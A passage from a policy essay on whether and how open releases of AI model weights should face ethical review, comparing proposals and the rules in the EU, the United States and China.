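Both proposals are mainly about security. Neither includes a step for asking whether people consented to the use of their work in training, or whether those who bear the risks of a release will share in its benefits. Tse and colleagues count the spread of power among the benefits of openness, but their three zones measure only risk. They also omit loss of human control over AI from their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

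The people affected have little part in either review. *Beyond the Binary* calls for public education about AI scams and deepfakes, which might help people protect themselves but would not give them a say in the release.

These gaps could let through a seriously unfair release. For example, an image model that people use mainly to make sexual pictures of women might never cross a red line for weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation.

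Other guidance recommends a broader review. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to consider fundamental rights, vulnerable groups, democratic processes and the environment when they decide whether to go ahead. It also advises them to track important risks that nobody can yet measure. The guidance is voluntary, and a developer would still have to decide how to weigh harm to one group against benefit to another.

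A panel like Stanford's could consider these questions while security specialists ran the technical tests. It would need members from outside the developer and universities, including people from the groups most at risk.

### Objections to review

Large companies might shape the reviews to suit themselves. They have the experts, so regulators will ask for their help, and they could favour expensive tests that only they can afford or limits that their models already meet. Z.ai has already helped to write a framework that applies to its own products. Companies' knowledge is useful, but a body that sells no models should set the limits. Stanford's panellists had a milder conflict of interest because they were judging colleagues. Stanford kept their first comments anonymous and had the panel's chairs handle the later exchanges.

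The time and money needed for review are a good reason to limit expensive tests to powerful models, but a weak argument against all review. One Stanford team described spending two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology. No one interviewed wanted a shorter statement, though nearly all said that a much heavier process would take too much time. Testing a large model by attacking it as a criminal would is far more expensive, and a small developer could not easily pay for it. A public institute could run such tests without charging the developer. A university that adapts a published model to a new language could rely on the original review and test only what it had changed.

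Reviewers' lack of power is a more serious problem, as the results from ICLR suggest, but giving every reviewer a veto would go too far. A compromise is to let reviewers delay publication for a fixed period and publish their reasons. A developer that still went ahead would at least have to answer them in public.

A developer that fails a review in one country could also publish in another. Nishi and colleagues describe a similar problem among conferences, and recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. A similar rule could require developers to tell regulators and hosting platforms about any review a model has failed.

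A review before release would not stop a rival from publishing an equivalent model without one. The review could still be worth doing, because defenders would learn from its findings what to expect.

### European Union

The EU's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. They must still publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including copyright holders' right to opt out of data mining. These duties give illustrators and writers some protection, but they do not require an ethical review of the release.

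A licence with too many conditions does not qualify. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, limits that depend on the user's size can disqualify a model. GLM-5.3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires very large AI providers to pass a security review.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as large-scale harm from the most capable models to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters that the model uses at a time and by the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

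6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵,

nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from 2024, performed about as well on many tests. But it uses only 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same estimate gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, but until then its developer may keep the exemption.

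Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt developers from these duties, and keeping a model private may not either, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code agrees to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before putting the model on the market. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the company must assign people within the company to oversee and own the risks, support and monitor the work, and provide assurance.

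The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days before it gained these powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

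The EU requires a review before the open release of the most capable models, and that review should cover fundamental rights as well as security. The developer carries out the review and does not need the European Commission's permission to release the model. The developer also has no general duty to hold a public hearing or wait for moral agreement.

The law can also apply to people who alter a published model. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or systemic risk becomes responsible for it as a provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rough threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing Llama 2's refusals took a tiny fraction of that, so a dangerous change can fall far below the threshold.

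### United States

No federal law requires an ethical review before a developer publishes a model's weights. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement, as Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions*. The government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models that same month may have made developers less willing to refuse access.

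Thirty days could be enough for a useful security review, since CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 within three weeks of the weights' release. But the government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check which risks it covers or what happens when a model does badly. Nothing public suggests that officials would ask about consent or fairness.

California goes a little further. A 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers must therefore do some examination in advance, but they still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

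Members of Congress have recently focused on where open models come from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative.

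Such a ban could work after a model's release, because the government can check what its contractors use. It would not stop criminals from using the same models. The recommendations in the chairs' report are not law, and a preference for American models would not by itself require anyone to review them before release.

### China

China's government encourages open release while keeping control over what AI services tell the public. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the country's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models and deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

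These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In 2024, TC260, a national standards committee, published requirements for generative AI services that list 31 risks, including discrimination and content that conflicts with "core socialist values". This review is partly moral, but the state chooses the values and does not wait for people to agree on them. The review also covers the hosted service, so it offers little protection to someone abroad who is harmed by a downloaded copy.

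Tse and colleagues report that TC260 has also written guidance for open models. In its AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2026, the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. The framework does not require a permit to publish weights.

China has a formal system of ethics review for research. Under rules in force since December 2023, universities and companies need approval from an ethics committee for some sensitive research, including some work on AI. Outside experts must normally carry out a second review of some projects, such as the development of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. A powerful language model could need this second review. But the rules cover research and development in general, and it is unclear whether a developer with approval to build a model needs another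 review before publishing its weights.
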